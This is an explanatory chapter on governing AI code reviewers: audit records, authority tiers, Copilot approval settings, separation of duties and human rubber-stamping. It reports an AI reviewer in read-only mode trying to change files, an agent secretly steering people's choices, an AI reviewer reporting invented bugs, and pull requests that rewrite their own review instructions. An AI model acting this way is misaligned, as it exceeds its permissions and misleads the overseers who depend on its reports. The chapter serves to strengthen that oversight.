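An owner may discover a defect long after accepting the work, when other work already depends on it. Cuadron and Gupta gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. When a mistake went unnoticed, the next request failed about twice as often, and the agents rarely found the mistake later. So the records have to cover the later work as well as the review.

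| What the owner needs to find out | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the reviewer examined the version that went into use | An identifier computed from the files, for both versions |
| What the reviewer had to work with | The request, criteria, files and instructions, exactly as the reviewer received them |
| Whether the review finished | The reviewer's raw reply and its exit status, a code that shows whether a program ended normally |
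| Whether the reported checks really ran | A log from the program that ran the commands |
| Whether the reviewer has changed since | Its model version and settings |
| Whether anyone had raised the problem | Every finding and reply, including withdrawn findings |
| Why the owner accepted the work | The decision, its date and the report the owner saw |
| What else the defect may affect | The later changes that build on the work |

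A single item missing from a review record can make the rest much less useful. Xu and Chen found that their software had counted a review as complete even if the reviewer's program had ended with an error after giving a verdict. They hadn't saved the exit status of each review, so they couldn't tell whether this had affected any of the 27 cases they had collected. They set all 27 aside and started again. Rerunning the reviewer can't replace a missing record, because a model may give a different answer the second time.

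*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for keeping records coherent across several agents to whoever operates the software that coordinates them.

The implementer, the reviewer and the owner should all be unable to change or delete a record. This includes the owner because they may have to explain to an employer or client why they accepted the work. A colleague or a separate service can hold the records and allow the agents' software only to add entries.

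Access permissions have to prevent a reviewer from changing files, because an instruction is not enough. When Xu and Chen ran a Codex reviewer in read-only mode and asked it to change files, it tried in all five trials. Every attempt failed, although the logs didn't show what blocked them.

*NovaFabric* (2026) argues that ordinary logs are inadequate for an audit, partly because nobody can tell whether they have been edited. A common remedy is a hash chain, which *AuditWeave* (2026) uses to link a conclusion to the evidence behind it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different code. Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the one before it, so editing an old entry breaks the link to the next.

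A hash chain doesn't reveal all tampering with a log. *PerceptFence* (2026) acknowledges that its chain can detect edited or reordered entries but not the removal of the most recent ones, so even an empty log passes its check. Someone who controls the whole log could also rewrite it and recompute every hash.

An outside witness can help with both problems, and *AIREP* (2026) includes one as an option in its protocol for recording AI decisions. A small team could email the log's latest hash and number of entries to a colleague every day. If the log later has fewer entries, or a different hash at that position, the colleague knows someone has altered it.

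These protections also preserve false entries, such as a reviewer's report that a failed test passed. The program that runs the test should therefore write the result directly to the log.

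## Deciding who may accept and who may reject

Good records let an owner see who accepted a defect, but the owner has to decide in advance whose acceptance counts. An AI reviewer's authority can range from only commenting on work to accepting work that no person has seen.

### Four levels of authority

At the lowest level of authority, the reviewer only comments, and people can ignore it. At the next level, it can block work until the implementer fixes the problem or a person overrules the objection. At the third, it may approve named kinds of work, such as corrections to help pages, without a person reading it. At the highest level, it may approve everything.

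The earlier example of 1,000 changes shows the downsides of each level. In that example, 100 changes are defective, and the reviewer rejects 80 of the defective changes and 90 good ones. Suppose a person judges every rejection correctly and notices half of the defects in the accepted changes they read. Also suppose that 600 of the 1,000 changes belong to the named classes and are defective as often as the rest.

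| The reviewer may | Changes a person reads | Defects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | 1,000 | 10 |
| Block | 1,000 | 10 |
| Approve the named classes | 502 | 16 |
| Approve everything | 170 | 20 |

Commenting and blocking have the same figures only because the person reads everything. If people ignored the reviewer's comments on 20 of the 80 defective changes and accepted those changes, another 20 defects would get through. Blocking would stop them, unless people had got used to overruling blocks.

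When a reviewer can block work, the work needs both its agreement and a person's, so a bad reviewer mostly delays good work, and whoever is waiting will notice and complain. If the reviewer can approve work, its agreement replaces the person's. A bad reviewer then lets defects through, and nobody has a reason to complain until a defect does damage.

Before giving an AI reviewer the power to block work, an owner most needs to know how often it rejects good work. For the power to approve, the most important measurement to check first is the share of accepted work that is defective.

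Wrongful blocks can still delay an urgent repair, or lead the implementer to spoil a correct change, as happened in Tanveer's experiment. Guo and colleagues' cascade rejected two thirds of the good patches, so it would nearly halt a project if its rejections were binding.

An AI reviewer that can only comment still takes up people's time. *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026) describes Sashiko, an AI reviewer that runs on many of the Linux kernel's mailing lists. It finds real bugs, but in difficult parts of the kernel it also reports bugs based on hardware details that don't exist. These reports are plausible enough that a maintainer has to spend time disproving them. Tabba considers such a finding worse than a missed bug. That can be true while people still review the patch, but it would be dangerous to assume of a reviewer that approves patches alone.

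### How GitHub counts approvals

On GitHub, administrators can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request into the project. A human reviewer can comment, approve or request changes. According to GitHub's September 2026 documentation, Copilot, GitHub's own AI, only comments by default, so its reviews don't count toward the required number.

Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot approve pull requests. The feature is in public preview and is off by default, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. An enterprise can keep it off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, which can leave it to each repository. A repository's administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but the assessment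 alone doesn't count as an approval.

These settings cover commenting, approving named classes of work and approving everything. The documentation describes no setting that lets Copilot request changes. A team that wants an AI reviewer to be able to block a merge can run one as an automated check and have GitHub require that check to pass.

If someone adds a commit after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it does with a human's. Otherwise the approval would cover code Copilot hadn't examined. Copilot doesn't review the new version automatically unless an administrator has turned that on, so somebody may have to request another review.

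Administrators can also require approval from particular people. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives the example of requiring two reviews from the security team for changes to authentication files. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) shows a similar rule for workflow files, which control a project's automated checks. A team can therefore let Copilot approve help pages and still require named people to approve payment code.

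The files that contain Copilot's review instructions need the same protection. GitHub notes that Copilot reads these instructions from the branch under review. This lets people test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a pull request change the rules for its own review. The instructions may be in several files, including `copilot-instructions.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `REVIEW.md`.

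According to GitHub's documentation from June 2026, Copilot's automatic reviews run at low effort by default, and the medium setting analyzes complex logic and security-sensitive code more deeply. Before letting Copilot approve work, an administrator should measure its performance at the effort setting the team will use.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means nobody can both carry out a sensitive action and authorise it. In an accounts department, for example, the clerk who enters a payment can't also approve it. A fraud then takes two people, and an honest mistake gets through only if both miss it.

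According to GitHub's documentation from May 2026, if a developer asks Copilot to create a pull request in a repository that requires approvals, the developer can approve it, but that approval doesn't count, so someone else has to approve it too.

The rule sensibly treats the person who made the request much like an author. They chose and described the task, so if they misunderstood something then, they are likely to misunderstand it again when they review the result. Without the rule, a developer could also avoid a colleague's review by having Copilot write the code. A colleague who tells Copilot how to rework the patch has also helped to write it, so a careful team would ask a third person to approve it.

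Copilot can now approve pull requests, which may create a way around this rule. GitHub's September announcement lists no exception for pull requests that Copilot itself wrote. If Copilot's approval counts on those, one developer could request a change, have Copilot write and approve it, and merge it without anyone else seeing it. A team can try this in a test repository. If the merge goes through, the team can require approval from a named group or limit Copilot's approvals to file paths where such merges would be acceptable.

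Using a different AI as the reviewer restores only part of the separation, because both models work from a request that one person wrote.

The rule also limits an owner who personally asks for a change. They can still refuse the result, and they are responsible for it if it goes into use, but they can't accept it alone. An owner who works alone has no second person to ask. An AI reviewer may catch some of their mistakes, but it doesn't provide separation of duties, because the owner can overrule it.

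### The case for replacing human inspection

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues in *The End of Code Review* that projects should stop requiring a person to inspect every change. He thinks inspection achieves little, and cites work at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews rarely find deep errors in logic. He also cites research in which developers at large companies spent 10% to 15% of their hours on reviews. A pull request often waits more than a day for a response.

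Monperrus expects human review to be worse still when an agent wrote the code. The code looks right, the tests pass, and proper scrutiny would take too much effort, so the person approves the change. If agents write faster, the review queue grows and people spend less time on each change. An AI reviewer can examine every change immediately, run the tests and try a fix. As AI reviewers improve, there are fewer defects that only a person would catch, but the person's time costs as much as before.

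The criticism of human review is the strongest part of this argument. For example, the people who checked GPT-4's answers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment did no better than if they had accepted every answer. But poor human review doesn't show that AI review is good enough to replace it. The paper reports no new experiment, and its main evidence of agents' ability is that they resolve more than 80% of the issues in SWE-bench. That benchmark is a set of real problems from GitHub projects, and it measures how well agents produce patches rather than how well they review them.

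The evidence on judging patches is less favourable. At its high effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong Django patches in Shen and colleagues' test. AI reviewers also found very few of the concerns people had raised about instruction files.

Monperrus expects AI reviewers to miss defects and proposes requiring several of them to agree before a change is accepted. This helps less when the reviewers make the same mistakes, and each additional reviewer with a veto blocks more good work. He also suggests letting reviewers answer "I don't know", but someone still has to decide those cases. He acknowledges that text in the work under review can mislead an AI reviewer, and that no defence fully solves this.

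He replies to the concern about accountability that ethical questions belong in the requirements and in monitoring after release. Clear requirements would help, but monitoring can detect harm only after it has begun, and someone must still be accountable for the decision to release.

His proposal is narrower than the paper's title suggests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. A person would also step in when the AI reviewer was uncertain. An AI's approval would be enough for small features, bug fixes, dependency updates and code reorganisation. The faulty Django guard would probably have been in this second group, so a person would have read it only if the reviewer had been uncertain.

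### The case for a human approval on every change

The opposite position is that a person should approve every change, however small. Nobody can be sure that a change is harmless until someone has read it, and the Django guard was only a few lines long. People also notice problems that AI reviewers miss. Reading every change helps them keep their knowledge of the software, which they will need when an AI can't repair it. A rule without exceptions is hard to weaken, because nobody can relabel a risky change as routine to meet a deadline.

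Current practice partly supports this position. For *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) analysed the writings of four experienced developers who were early adopters of coding agents, then surveyed a wider group. In 2025, the early adopters let agents draft specifications and suggest alternatives but made the decisions about architecture themselves. By 2026, agents were doing much more of the work, but people were still accountable. Ververs and colleagues call their study exploratory. It shows that developers can delegate a great deal and remain accountable, but not that a person must approve each change.

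The main objection is that the rule guarantees an approval without guaranteeing that anyone examined the work. At 20 minutes each, reading 1,000 changes takes 333 hours. A team without those hours will read everything faster, including the few changes that could do serious damage. The rule therefore works for a team whose reviewers can keep up with its implementers.

The Linux kernel applies a related rule to a very large number of changes. Every patch needs a "Signed-off-by" line, with which the contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add this line. The human who submits the patch has to review all the AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An AI that finds a bug must leave it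 to a person to send the report to the maintainers.

In September 2026, the same policy also told contributors to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag, but that requirement was gone by early November. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that maintainers agreed to drop it at a meeting on 8 October. Only 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried the tag, about 10%, while one maintainer guessed that 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash.

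The maintainers gave up a rule they couldn't enforce. The sign-off is easier to enforce because anyone can see whether it is there. It identifies who is responsible for the patch, but it can't prove that this person read the code. The submitter is also not an independent second reader, and a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept the patch.

The kernel also uses AI reviewers extensively. According to Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026), the developer Jakub Kicinski wrote in August that several leading models examine each patch to try to weed out invented findings. A project can therefore use AI review on a large scale and still have a person answer for every contribution.

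### The case for matching authority to risk

On the third view, people should spend their time where a mistake would cost the most. A person's reading pays for itself when

share of AI-accepted work that is defective × share of those defects the person would catch × cost of a defect > cost of reading

In the example, about 2.4% of the work the reviewer accepts is defective, and the person would notice half of those defects. Reading an accepted change therefore has about a 1.2% chance of catching a defect. If reading takes 20 minutes, it saves time on average when a defect would cause more than about 28 hours of work. A fault that pays customers twice could easily cause that much work, while a typo in a help page would not.

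With the improved implementer, only about 0.45% of accepted work is defective, so the break-even point rises to about 148 hours. In this sense, Monperrus is right that human inspection loses value as AI improves, provided that people catch the same share of the remaining defects. But where one defect could cost millions, a human reader is still worthwhile by this calculation.

The formula leaves out what people learn from reading the code, and it depends on a guess about how much damage a defect would do. A few rare disasters may account for most of the damage, so the average damage from past defects can be far too low as an estimate.

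Sorting work by risk is also harder than it looks. A rule that lets the reviewer approve every `.md` file, because most are documentation, would also let it approve changes to AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which contain instructions for AI agents. Changes to tests can look low-risk too, but removing a test can let a later defect through. The team should classify files by what they can affect, and neither the implementer nor the person who wants the change should choose the class.

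A team under pressure may also keep moving work into the lower classes because nothing has visibly gone wrong. To prevent this, the team can require good audit results for a kind of work before giving the reviewer more authority over it.

Despite these problems, risk is the best basis for most teams. Monperrus's own exceptions depend on it, and a team that wants a person to approve everything can put all its work in the highest risk class.

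### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act also ties human oversight to risk. Its current oversight rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers only high-risk AI systems. Oversight measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop the system safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve each output. Its strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

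An AI that reviews ordinary code is unlikely to be high-risk under the EU AI Act. The high-risk uses include employment, education, critical infrastructure and credit assessment. If a payments company used AI to decide who gets credit, the system would need human oversight while running, but Article 14 has no rule on who must approve changes to its code. Using an AI reviewer's verdicts to rate developers might fall within the employment category, so a company that does this should get legal advice.

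These obligations don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for employment or credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The stand-alone systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026.

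An owner can still use the article's list to test their own arrangements. If nobody on the team has the permissions or the knowledge to overrule the reviewer, the reviewer has more authority than the policy was meant to give it.

### A policy for a payments team

In an invented example, ten developers run a shop's payment system, and four of them form a payments security group. An AI writes most of the code, Copilot reviews it, and a second AI reviewer runs as a check that can block a merge. The head of the team owns all the work.

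| Tier | Work | The AI reviewers may | Who else must approve | Who may overrule a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help pages and translations | Approve or block | Nobody | Any developer who didn't ask for the change |
| 2 | Reports, internal tools and most other code | Comment or block | One developer who didn't ask for the change | A developer who didn't ask for the change, with a written reason |
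| 3 | Payments, refunds, login, the database, tests, workflow files and AI instructions | Comment or block | Two members of the security group who didn't ask for the change | The same two people, with a written reason and evidence |

In tier 1, the owner has in effect accepted a whole class of work in advance but is still responsible for each change. A change that touches several tiers follows the rules of the highest one. Unclassified files belong to tier 3 until the security group moves them.

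The team can set up most of this with GitHub's existing rules. Every merge requires one approval, and Copilot can give that approval only for the tier 1 paths. The other tiers require approvals from a named group. If Copilot doesn't approve a help page, a developer can.

Two members of the security group have to approve any change to the AI reviewers' instructions, in a pull request that contains nothing else. The AI reviewers then have to pass the team's test set again before their approvals count. Since an administrator can widen Copilot's authority in the settings without opening a pull request, only the owner and one member of the security group have administrator rights. Each tells the other about any change to the settings, and the team records it.

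**Overruling a rejection.** Suppose a developer asks for faster refunds, and the blocking reviewer rejects the result because a repeated request refunds the customer twice. The developer thinks the test is wrong but can't overrule the rejection because they requested the change. Two members of the security group run the test and compare it with the acceptance criteria. If the criteria say that a repeated request must pay only once, the rejection stands. If the test mistakenly used two separate purchases, they can overrule the rejection and record what they found.

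GitHub warns that Copilot doesn't receive replies to its comments and may repeat a comment that someone has already resolved. The people who decide therefore need to record their reasons where the next human reviewer will find them.

Rejecting work that an AI has accepted needs no such procedure. Any developer can stop a change before release, and the owner can refuse one at any time. Whoever rejects the work should explain why, but it stays out of use in the meantime.

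**Reversing an acceptance.** Suppose both reviewers and both people miss the double refund. Of the shop's 10,000 daily refund requests, 200 are repeats, so the fault causes about 200 extra payments a day. The developer on call may undo the change without waiting for the usual approvals, and neither AI can block this. The reversal could also contain a mistake, particularly if later code depends on the faulty version, so a member of the security group reviews it by the next working day.

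Restoring the old code doesn't bring the money back. The team also has to find every refund made while the fault was live, pick out the duplicates and decide whether to ask customers to return the money. Every tier 3 change must therefore come with a plan for switching it off and for identifying the payments it affected. The team applies each change to only 5% of refunds on the first day, which would have limited the damage here to about 10 extra payments.

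This policy saves little time. Suppose 100 changes arrive each week, 30 in tier 1, 55 in tier 2 and 15 in tier 3. People then give 55 approvals in tier 2 and 30 in tier 3, and look at perhaps 5 rejections in tier 1. That is 90 readings, against 100 if one person approved every change. The main benefit is that two people now read each change that could move money. To save much more time, the team would have to move some of tier 2 into tier 1, and it should first audit a random sample of that work to see which faulty changes the AI reviewers would have accepted.

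## Keeping the human's decision informed

The payments team's policy names the people who must approve each change, but it can't ensure that they read what they approve. An owner who accepts work without examining it has the final say in name only, and this can happen gradually, without anyone choosing it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company through such a shift.

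### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set its engineers a target of using AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were each submitting about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written.

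The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each person had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
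| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The median human reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Someone may read a change carefully and approve it without comment because they found nothing to object to. But if people had read twice as many changes as closely as before, and the work had been about as good, we would expect twice as many reviews with comments. We can't tell from the counts whether the work improved, the AI reviewers raised the problems first, or people looked less closely.

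When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, they found that the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the target took effect, the AI-written ones also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. The decline in human review therefore seems to come more from the volume of work than from special trust in AI-written code.

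The company sped up by sending a smaller share of its work through careful human review, which its overall waiting times did not show. Late in the study, it also began to let AI review and automatic approval handle some pull requests. At the peak in 2025, nine out of ten merged pull requests took no more than about 66 hours from first commit to merge, and this figure then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, the same measure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, above its earlier level of 63.

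Open-source projects show a similar decline in comments, although most of their pull requests still get a human review. Bodkin and colleagues studied projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, both in early 2024 and in 2026. But by June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code in those reviewed pull requests had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level. For pull requests with traces of AI use, they were down to 36% of that level. Comments per line are only a rough measure of attention, because the drop may partly reflect longer code that is no harder to understand.

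### What a flat revert rate shows

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed flat or fell slightly. It would probably have risen if the thinner review had let through many changes that obviously broke something.

The researchers also checked whether bug fixes followed AI-written pull requests. In the week after such a pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. These authors were more active in general, without a noticeable shift toward bug fixes. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage.

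A revert happens only if someone notices a defect, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a new fix. The faulty Django guard might never have led to a revert, because a programmer who passed in the integer 1 would have seen no error, just as before the patch. People who examine less of the code may also notice fewer of its defects.

Although the share of reverts fell slightly, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number of reverts nearly tripled. Bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

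Even if quality did stay the same, the reason would be unclear. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the lost human reviews may never have caught much, as Monperrus would expect. Another owner therefore can't use this result to justify dropping human review. A random audit of accepted work would be better evidence.

### What developers say about their own reviews

For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-written code. Half said they sometimes approved such code without fully understanding it because rewriting it would take too long, and 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

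Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. An owner who examines only the patch can't tell whether an agent read a file of passwords or sent data to an outside service, because these actions may leave no trace there. Many agents ask for permission before such actions, but 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code and 67% among the others, which is not a significant difference.

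Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make respondents more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

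Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to let through four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check.

These answers are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, suspicious and unusually fast ones. Approving a familiar, harmless action without close review can be sensible. The survey is better evidence that many developers feel overwhelmed than it is of exactly how many approve work blindly.

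### What the figures from AI companies measure

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that people review less than 0.01% of the activity of leading AI companies' internal AI agents. The report derives this figure from statements by OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI's statement came from its March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said its system had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of agents' work on their tasks) over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to staff for review, and many came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. One thousand is 0.01% of 10 million and 0.001% of 100 million, the range that Pistillo and colleagues give for OpenAI.

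At Anthropic, AI monitors reportedly flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week, and people review about 50 of those. This implies that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that people read about one in every one to two million. The estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

Both figures describe monitoring, in which an AI searches records of agents' activity for misbehaviour and people examine a few of the alerts. They don't measure how much finished work people at these companies check before accepting it, so they don't show that the share is below 0.01%. An engineer could read every line of a patch, and the transcript of the agent that wrote it would still count as unreviewed.

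Pistillo and colleagues note that public data mainly covers monitoring, so an outsider can't calculate the equivalent figure for finished work. There are only hints, such as a company's warning, quoted in the report, that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

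If people read 50 of 100,000 alerts, as in the Anthropic figures, automatic filters and summaries determine what happens to the other 99,950. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated the summaries or the human review that followed. An owner who receives more reviewer reports than they can read is in a similar position, because whatever selects or summarises the reports also influences the decision.

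### Automation bias

People defer to machines even when they have time to check, a tendency called automation bias. An owner with this bias may overlook a defect because the reviewer didn't mention it, or reject sound work because the reviewer called it faulty.

The habit is hard to break because it usually works. In the earlier example with the original implementer, 97.6% of the changes the reviewer accepted were sound. An owner who read all of them would rarely find a problem and might conclude that reading them was a waste of time. Wu and colleagues cite a related point from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, that the less often an automatic system fails, the less practice people get at catching the remaining failures.

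Recent experiments, such as the one by Recchia and colleagues, suggest that a person's approval can add very little. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent advised people while secretly favouring one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They don't say how often people chose it without the agent's advice, so it is unclear how much the agent influenced them.

Relying on AI may also weaken the knowledge that people need to judge its work. Bodkin and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI were worse afterwards at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't significantly faster. The experiments tested learning, not review, but an owner who has an AI write code in an unfamiliar language may also struggle to read it and find its bugs.

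People seem to check more when they feel accountable, as they did in the 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues. The finding is about how accountable people felt, so naming an owner in a policy may not be enough. The owner has to expect questions about their decisions. The experiments also took place long before language models could write a convincing defence of their own work.

### Comprehension audits

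Bodkin and colleagues propose a way of asking. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors examine whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The proposal is for leading AI companies, and the auditors would work inside the company for months. An audit would go as follows:

1. The auditors select a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some at random and others because the work is important or shows warning signs, such as fewer review comments per line of code.
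2. They study the code, the results and the records without telling the people responsible. They may drop a case that looks low-risk, but not one they drew at random.
3. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to learn what they should already have known. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the contribution goes on hold.
4. In an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display things, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. For every important question, at least one of them must know the answer.
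5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They judge what people understood when they approved the work, and a single critical gap is enough for a failure.
6. A conditional pass comes with a deadline for closing the gaps. After a failure, the company pauses the release of everything that depends on the contribution until the team shows that it understands the work. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues in the meantime.

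The contributors don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully explain it yet. They also face no personal punishment, since people who feared for their careers would try to hide what they don't know.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built a program that runs many experiments and automatically passes the best-scoring model to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and gives good reasons for the scoring method. An auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the leader says the program leaves it out. The code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody on the team knows whether this has ever happened, and the team fails the audit.

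In this story, colleagues had reviewed every pull request and all the automatic checks had passed. The gap appeared only when the auditor asked a second, more specific question, which a fixed questionnaire might not have included.

Passing the audit doesn't mean the work is correct, so an audit of this kind can't replace a review of the work itself. In a second invented case, an engineer reruns a test after an odd result and reports only the second run. The engineer admits there is no good justification for leaving out the first, but the team still passes because the engineer understands what happened and can discuss the weakness.

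### What the audits would cost

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take three months, about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time (45 per audit) and 150 hours of company staff time (7 per audit). This excludes the time needed to give the auditors access and teach them the company's systems. If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, 22 random audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure.

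A large AI company could easily afford this, but for the ten-person payments team, a single audit would take more than a working week of an outside expert's time.

A bigger problem is that nobody has tried it. We don't know whether two auditors would give the same grade, whether teams would rehearse good answers, or whether the audits would lead to fewer defects. A company that pays its auditors might also choose lenient ones. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that even a pilot could be hard to interpret. If it found no gaps, the staff might understand their work well, or the examination might be bad at revealing ignorance. A pilot could partly settle this by also examining a few people on work they had no part in, since a useful examination should fail them.

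A small team could try a version that takes much less work. Once a week, a colleague picks a change that the owner recently approved and questions the owner about it for ten minutes, without AI. For the Django patch, the colleague could ask which values the guard rejects and how the owner knows. An owner who had read only the implementer's summary would probably answer that it rejects everything except True and False. The colleague could then ask about the integer 1. If the owner can't answer the questions, the change goes back for review. This version is also untested, and Bodkin and colleagues leave extending the method to ordinary software for future research.

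### A two-hour attention budget

An owner can understand only as much work as they have time to read. Suppose the reviewer accepts 40 changes a day, and examining one properly takes 20 minutes. Examining all 40 would take more than 13 hours, so an owner with two hours a day can examine six. A reasonable split is the four riskiest, according to the team's risk tiers, and two chosen at random from the other 36.

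The owner could instead skim all 40 changes for three minutes each. Which approach is better depends on how unevenly the risk is spread. Suppose the four riskiest changes account for half of the expected damage from defects, and the owner notices half of the defects in any change they examine properly. Examining those four then prevents 25% of the expected damage. Examining the two random changes prevents only about 1.4% more, because they are 2 of the 36 changes that account for the other half of the damage. Skimming would be better only if the owner could notice more than about 26% of the defects in a change in three minutes.

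If every change carried the same risk, examining six out of 40 would prevent only 7.5% of the expected damage, and skimming might well be better. So the budget works only if someone can tell in advance which changes are risky.

The two random changes mainly check that judgment. If serious defects keep turning up in them, the team is sorting its work badly. They also add up to 150 audits in 75 working days, which is enough for the kind of estimate described earlier, but only for the less risky work.

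The order in which the owner reads things may also matter, because someone who sees an "accept" verdict first is more likely to look for confirmation. The owner could spend the first five minutes reading the request and the acceptance criteria and writing down an input that might break the change, then ten minutes reading the patch and trying that input. They could leave the reviewer's report and the log of the implementer's actions for the last five. With the Django patch, the owner is most likely to think of the integer 1 before reading a list of tests that all passed.

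The owner is still responsible for the other 34 changes, but the record should say that the team accepted them under its policy and that the owner did not examine them. If all 40 carry the same approval, nobody can later tell which ones a person understood. Changes that require a person's approval can't be among the 34, so they have to wait until the owner reaches them.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

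Any sign that an owner has stopped examining work can have an innocent explanation, so people should check before concluding that the owner has stopped.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner approves changes faster than anyone could read them | They followed the work while it was under way | Examine fewer changes, and record the rest as not examined |
| Approvals without comment grow with the amount of work | The work has improved | Have a colleague re-examine a random sample of them |
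| The owner almost never disagrees with the reviewer | The reviewer is nearly always right | Have the owner write down a verdict before seeing the reviewer's |
| The owner can't explain a change they approved last week | A colleague on the team understands it | Ask the colleague, or send the change back for review |
| The queue gets shorter although nobody has more time to read | The changes have become simpler | Count how many changes skipped human review |
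| People approve every permission request at once | Most of the requests are trivial | Let harmless actions run without asking, and log all actions |

The last remedy follows advice from Wu and colleagues, who cite research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. People may answer more carefully if they get fewer requests. Wu and colleagues also advise managers to count supervision as work and leave time for it. In their survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% found at least half of the listed supervision tasks very or extremely demanding.

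A team can test the owner more directly by planting defects, as it can with the AI reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers some deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and measuring how many they override. The Transportation Security Administration already does something similar at US airports, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray screens. A colleague could add a defect to a copy of a change, attach a report from the reviewer accepting the change, and see whether the owner objects. People who suspect a test tend to be more careful, so the owner's real catch rate is probably lower than the measured one.

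### Slowing the implementer

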